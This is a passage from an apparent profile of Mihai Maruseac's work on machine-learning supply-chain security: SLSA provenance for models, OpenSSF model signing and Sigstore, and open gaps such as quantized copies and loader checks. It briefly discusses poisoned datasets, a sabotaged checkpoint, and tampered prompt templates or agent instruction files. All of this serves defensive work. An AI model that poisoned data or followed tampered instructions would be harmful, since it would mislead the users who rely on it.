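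SLSA grew out of Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal Google system. Borg runs Google's software across its data centres, and Binary Authorization stops any single employee from putting unapproved code into production. Other people must review the code, and a hardened system must build it and produce a tamper-evident record of the sources. Google published a general version as SLSA in 2021 and soon donated it to OpenSSF.

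Google had made less progress with models, and in April 2024 it was still "in the process of adopting" SLSA for them. The signed record would tie each model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider could not replace the weights unnoticed. Google also catalogued models and datasets, recording a unique identifier, owner, location and hash for each version, so engineers could trace a job back to the exact data it used. However, Google did not yet sign its datasets, and Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledged that its data provenance did not establish the datasets' integrity.

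They described three ways to collect provenance, each with a drawback. Developers can add logging to the libraries that load data and save models, but it is hard to cover every way that data get in. Engineers can search the low-level logs of all file access, but these are difficult to match to particular models and datasets. A sandbox can block every input that a job has not declared, but the organisation has to make all its teams use it.

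They also left open how detailed the record should be. Recording every example, rather than only the dataset's name, would let someone check whether a particular text was in the training data, but it would take more space and effort.

### How far models resemble software packages

Maruseac is the third of six authors on a later paper, *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that open models carry serious supply chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them. They propose signatures for models and cryptographic proofs about which data went into training.

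The slides in *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, mark eight points where an attacker can interfere with open source software, from the source code to the finished package. The diagram for models has the same eight points, with "train" in place of "build" and "model hub" in place of "package registry". Machine learning researchers had already studied attacks through training data extensively, and Meiklejohn and colleagues wanted to draw attention to the other attacks. The comparison works well for attacks such as breaking into a hub and replacing a file, which are much the same whether the file contains a program or a model.

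It works less well for data, because nobody can read through a huge dataset after every update the way programmers can review each change to source code. Chaudhuri and colleagues also point out that datasets often change without getting a new version number, and that training is often a series of improvised steps that no one records in one place.

The most important difference is probably that training is hard to reproduce. With some software, an outsider can repeat the build from the recorded inputs and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the outsider has confirmed the record without trusting its author. Repeating a large training run is very expensive, and even the same inputs may produce slightly different weights. Users of a model therefore depend much more on the honesty of whoever signed its provenance.

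Special hardware could reduce this dependence. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combined trusted hardware with public logs to make training records harder to falsify, and tried their prototype on two example pipelines. This gives users more reason to believe the records, but an accurate record can still describe a bad dataset.

Provenance can establish that a model was trained on a dataset with a particular hash, but the hash doesn't show whether the dataset was poisoned. In the customer reviews example, the graph became useful only after someone had discovered the poison. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which Maruseac helped edit for the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), similarly notes that a signature does not guarantee that a model performs well or fairly. It suggests adding signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. Users who discover that a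 claim was false can stop trusting whoever signed it, though by then they may already have used the model.

A further problem is getting people to check. Hugging Face, the largest model hub, had more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to the defence think tank RUSI. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for instance because loading them could run malicious code. It found 3,757 of these models, or 22%, in code across 5,040 GitHub repositories. One popular text classifier had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which used a safer file format.

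Nguyen and colleagues then analysed 1,156 Python files for common ways of using the flagged models. None of the patterns they found included a check of the model's provenance. Some developers may have checked their downloads by other means, or added the models before the warnings appeared. Even so, the study suggests better records alone will not protect many people, because these models already had public warnings and a developer who ignores a warning is unlikely to read a provenance file. The checks would have to run automatically, in the hub or in the software that loads the model.

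### The Secure AI Framework and the Coalition for Secure AI

The 2024 paper belongs to a series on Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a set of principles for protecting AI systems. Maruseac described himself in 2025 as co-lead of a SAIF workstream. The paper and the NIST talk also show that he worked on the framework. In a 2024 OpenSSF podcast, he said his part was mostly model signing and supply chain integrity.

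The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that develops guidance on AI security, and its founding members include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. One of its first three workstreams covers the AI supply chain and, according to Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, follows Google's work on extending SLSA to models. Dave LaBianca, a Google security director on CoSAI's governing board, said in the same podcast that the idea for this work began in conversations with Maruseac, others at Google and Jay White of Microsoft. LaBianca's account is better evidence of Maruseac's influence than Maruseac's biographies, though it comes from a colleague.

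He was one of five editors of *Signing ML Artifacts*, which the workstream published in September 2025, when its three leads were from Cohere, Wiz and Microsoft. Unlike his earlier work, *Signing ML Artifacts* states that AI supply chains have unique vulnerabilities that "demand novel solutions", but it still recommends hashes, signatures and signed provenance. Its main addition is signed claims about a model's properties, which it describes as necessary because machine learning systems are so complex.

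## Model signing, the OpenSSF working group and the move to OpenAI

In 2025, most of the record-keeping that Maruseac and his colleagues had proposed for models was still a plan, but software for signing models already worked. Engineers from several companies built it together in OpenSSF's AI/ML Security Working Group.

### The working group

OpenSSF's technical council approved the working group on 5 September 2023. Its members work on the security of AI systems and on using AI to make other software more secure. They meet online every two weeks, and anyone may join.

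Under OpenSSF's charter for the group, the lead runs discussions, looks for consensus, holds votes when necessary and handles communications. A co-lead helps and stands in when the lead is away. Each member has one vote, so the lead cannot decide technical questions alone.

Maruseac's title varies between sources. The minutes for December 2023 list him and Jay White of Microsoft as chairs, while both are leads in OpenSSF's podcast of September 2024. An April 2025 blog post has "lead" in Maruseac's byline and "chairs" in his biography. He "co-leads" the group in the slides for OpenSSF's September 2025 talk *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, and an October 2025 copy of the group's own page lists him and White as co-chairs. In July 2026 OpenSSF introduced him as "the lead". These are probably loose names for one job, which he shared with White from at least December 2023 to October 2025. The latest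 wording could mean that he now leads alone, but OpenSSF did not mention White leaving.

*Spotlight on the OpenSSF AI/ML Working Group* (Maruseac and White, 2024) explained that the group could not solve every problem in AI security and would concentrate on work that could make a significant difference in a reasonable time. Members voted unanimously to set up a subgroup on model signing after a presentation by people from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company. They also began to discuss how people should report vulnerabilities in AI applications, but that project moved slowly, and in October 2025 the group was still considering whether to form a subgroup for it.

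OpenSSF's AI/ML Security Working Group also wrote a guide with another OpenSSF group on how to instruct AI code assistants to produce safer code. Its other projects include a white paper on securing machine learning pipelines, a free course and two more subgroups. One subgroup works on cyber reasoning systems, which find and fix software flaws automatically, and the other on protecting agents built on language models. Maruseac's part in these projects is unclear, but he was much more closely involved in the model signing project, which he chaired.

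### How model signing works

A downloaded model is usually a directory of files. Besides the weights, it may contain settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes how the group's software signs and verifies such a directory:

1. The program computes a hash of every file. It can also split very large files into pieces and hash each piece.
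2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement in a standard format called in-toto and signs the statement.
4. It saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged and can be in any format.
5. Before using the model, the recipient's program checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed manifest.

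Suppose a publisher signs a model with three files, and someone later changes the settings on a download site. With shortened, made-up hashes, the recipient's program finds:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the download |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Settings | a940 | 03bf |
| Tokenizer | 5d28 | 5d28 |

The second row differs, so verification fails for the whole model, even though the weights are intact.

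The attacker could try to hide the change by writing 03bf into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with another identity. That signature would be valid, so the recipient has to tell the program which signer to expect. Adding a fourth file normally makes verification fail too. Since version 1.1, users have been able to have the program ignore files that are not in the manifest, which is convenient but lets an added file through unchecked.

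### Sigstore and ordinary keys

In traditional signing, the publisher signs with a private key and everyone else verifies the signature with the matching public key. The publisher has to protect the private key for years and, if someone steals it, warn everyone who relies on it. Many developers do this badly or not at all.

Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method for all machine learning pipelines. It works as follows:

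1. The signer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training job can use an identity of its own.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the model and enters the signature and certificate in a public log, from which nobody can delete entries.
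4. It saves proof of the log entry with the signature, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

People call this keyless signing because the signer has no key to look after. It moves much of the risk to the login account, since anyone who takes over the account can sign models as its owner. If a rogue employee signs a model as the company, the company can find the entry in the log, but only if it is watching. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log and has been developing a tool that does this for them.

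The software also accepts ordinary keys and certificates. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast, Maruseac said that many organisations do not yet have Sigstore, and that others do not want to replace their existing signing system when they start signing models. He called support for the older methods a "stopgap".

### From version 1.0 to plans for 2.0

In April 2024, Maruseac and White expected a stable release "in the coming weeks", but Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues did not announce it until 4 April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It was a joint project of engineers at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer.

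Sigstore's *Releases* page shows that Maruseac wrote much of the code in the final months before version 1.0. He made 27 of the 47 changes in the test release 0.3.0 and all seven in version 0.3.1. Many were small, such as renaming or removing code, but he also reorganised the programming interface and introduced a new format for the signed content. This record is much better evidence of his own work than the TensorFlow advisories.

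The developers had tried several formats during testing and kept only one for version 1.0. Maruseac said in the podcast that some early adopters were already using one of the others, so the release caused compatibility problems for them. Version 1.0.1 restored the ability to verify their older signatures, deliberately reproducing the bugs in the software that had made them. Maruseac did not name the adopters, but NVIDIA was probably one, since it says it began signing in March 2025, before the stable release.

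Version 1.0.1 also fixed a more serious bug. When verification failed, the command-line scripts also reported that it had passed and exited with a success code. An automated system relying on that code would have accepted a tampered model.

On 25 June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues published the signature format separately from the software, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The existing tools were in Python, but people who package models in containers often prefer Go, and those who need high performance may use C++ or Rust. A common specification lets programmers write tools in any of these languages that can verify one another's signatures. Maruseac also wanted later versions to remain compatible with earlier ones, to avoid repeating the trouble with 1.0.

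Version 1.1 followed that autumn and added support for hardware security keys, private Sigstore installations and another hashing method. Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, fixed a bug that made signing fail with the default settings.

Version 1.1.1 was still the newest release in May 2026. In July Maruseac said that 1.2 would come soon, with features from outside contributors, but he gave no date for 2.0. Before releasing 2.0, the developers had to agree on how to keep several signed claims about a model in one file. The package page for 1.1.1 still lists the software as "alpha", a label for early versions, although the OMS announcement had called the specification ready for adoption.

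### Use at NVIDIA and Kaggle

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, although Maruseac gave the starting date as April. A separate NVIDIA security document describes complete coverage as an "eventual goal", but it is undated and may describe an earlier stage. NVIDIA signs with its own certificate, the traditional method that Maruseac considers a stopgap.

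Checking signatures is less routine than signing models. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with a list of checksums, which are hashes used to detect changes. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* manual describes checking the signature as a separate task for the user, who has to find the exact version of the model, download the model, signature and certificate, and run the verification program. A security team might do this, but most other users probably won't.

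Kaggle, Google's model hub, began with a trial of model signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an "experiment" and a "prototyped implementation", though it also says that Kaggle had integrated OMS. Authors upload models with their usual tools, and Kaggle signs each model with the uploader's Kaggle identity, stores the signature beside the model and displays the result on the site. Access controls determine who may sign for an organisation, so an impostor cannot simply upload a model as Meta.

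A year later, Maruseac described signing and verification at Kaggle in the present tense, so the system had probably gone beyond a trial. He did not say how many of Kaggle's models have signatures. A signature made at upload offers less protection than one made at the end of training, because it cannot reveal changes made between training and upload.

Hugging Face is the main gap in model signing. In the GitHub discussion *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean noted that Hugging Face did not sign uploads and that the project planned to approach it. Publishers can still sign their own models. IBM signs its Granite models, partly to get feedback on the method.

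### What signatures leave open

A valid signature does not show that a model is safe. Google's announcement of version 1.0 also stated the assumption that nobody has compromised the system used to train the model.

Maruseac gave an example of this assumption failing in the podcast. Interns had sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering a checkpoint saved partway through training, and the jobs then resumed from the altered checkpoint. Signing the finished model would not have revealed this, because the damage was already in the files when the program hashed them. Signing every checkpoint and verifying it before training resumed might have caught the change, provided the saboteurs could not sign checkpoints too.

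#### Quantized copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Someone other than the original developer often makes these copies, and the developer's signature does not cover them.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for these copies, and could assess 198. None of the 198 published enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. The missing information included the compiler and processor settings, which can slightly change the rounding of the weights and therefore the hash.

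Liu and Tsai could reproduce some of the files, though. They tried eight from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information was not enough, but after supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the systems they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

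Maruseac proposes a signed statement, called an attestation, that one model is a quantized version of another. This would link the copy to the original, but someone who tampered with the copy could sign the same statement. Liu and Tsai therefore want whoever makes the copy to sign a full list of the inputs and settings, so that others can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This check is realistic because quantizing a model takes far less computation than training it. The check would fit into Maruseac's plan if the attestation included that list.

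#### Templates and agent files

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) warn in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that prompt templates, scripts and configuration files can change what users see without changing the weights, and that these files are much less well protected. OMS covers such files if they are in the model's directory when the publisher signs it, but many reach users separately.

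Maruseac wants to extend signing to datasets and to the text files that tell AI agents what to do. He expects this to need little new code. The software already treats a model as a collection of files, so the developers mainly have to add a label for each new kind of content. Signatures would let users detect changes made after signing, but not malicious instructions written by the original author.

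#### Checks when a model loads

Many people never check a model, and a check at download does not detect later changes. Maruseac suggested that users can verify a model once and keep it in storage that nobody can alter, or that frameworks such as PyTorch could verify models whenever they load them and stop if the check fails. Verification by frameworks would protect even people who have never heard of model signing, but in July 2026 he still described it as a future possibility. He also wanted tools such as Ollama, which download models in the background, to add verification.

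#### One file for many claims

An OMS signature file can hold only one kind of claim, so a model that has gone through several rounds of training, conversion and testing could end up with tens of extra files, which Maruseac said "doesn't really scale". The developers first proposed a single text file with one signed attestation per line.

In ralphbean's example, the model's developer adds the first lines, with a signature and a record of how the model was made. The hub adds its own signature. A company that downloads the model adds the results of its security review and quality tests, and its servers check for these before running the model.

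Anyone who handles the file could also delete a line. The model's signature could cover the whole file to prevent this, but then every new attestation would invalidate the signature. In a second GitHub discussion, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues for keeping the signature and the attestations separate. Users would set rules for which attestations they require and from whom, and reject a model if one is missing.

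This works for attestations that a user knows to expect, such as a passed security review, but less well for unfavorable results. If someone deletes a signed report of a failed test, a user who did not require that test will not notice. Maruseac acknowledged the deletion problem in July 2026 and added that some tools might not understand every kind of claim. The group had not yet chosen a format.

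### OpenAI

Maruseac moved from Google to OpenAI between 24 September 2025 and 13 May 2026. The slides for the OpenSSF talk listed him as a Staff Software Engineer at Google on the first date, and his Haskell forum profile, mihaimaruseac, listed him at OpenAI by the second. His undated Sessionize biography still lists Google and is out of date.

The profile lists his job as "Building AGI [artificial general intelligence] with Privacy and Security". AI companies give his title, Member of Technical Staff, to many engineers and researchers, so it indicates little about his seniority or duties. In the July 2026 podcast he said he was "going to work on security and privacy at OpenAI", which suggests he was still fairly new there.

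He did not describe any particular project. The mention of privacy may mean a partial return to the subject of his doctorate, but security and privacy work at an AI company can cover almost anything from protecting user data to guarding model weights. He named NVIDIA and Kaggle, but not OpenAI, as users of model signing. He was still leading the OpenSSF working group after leaving Google.
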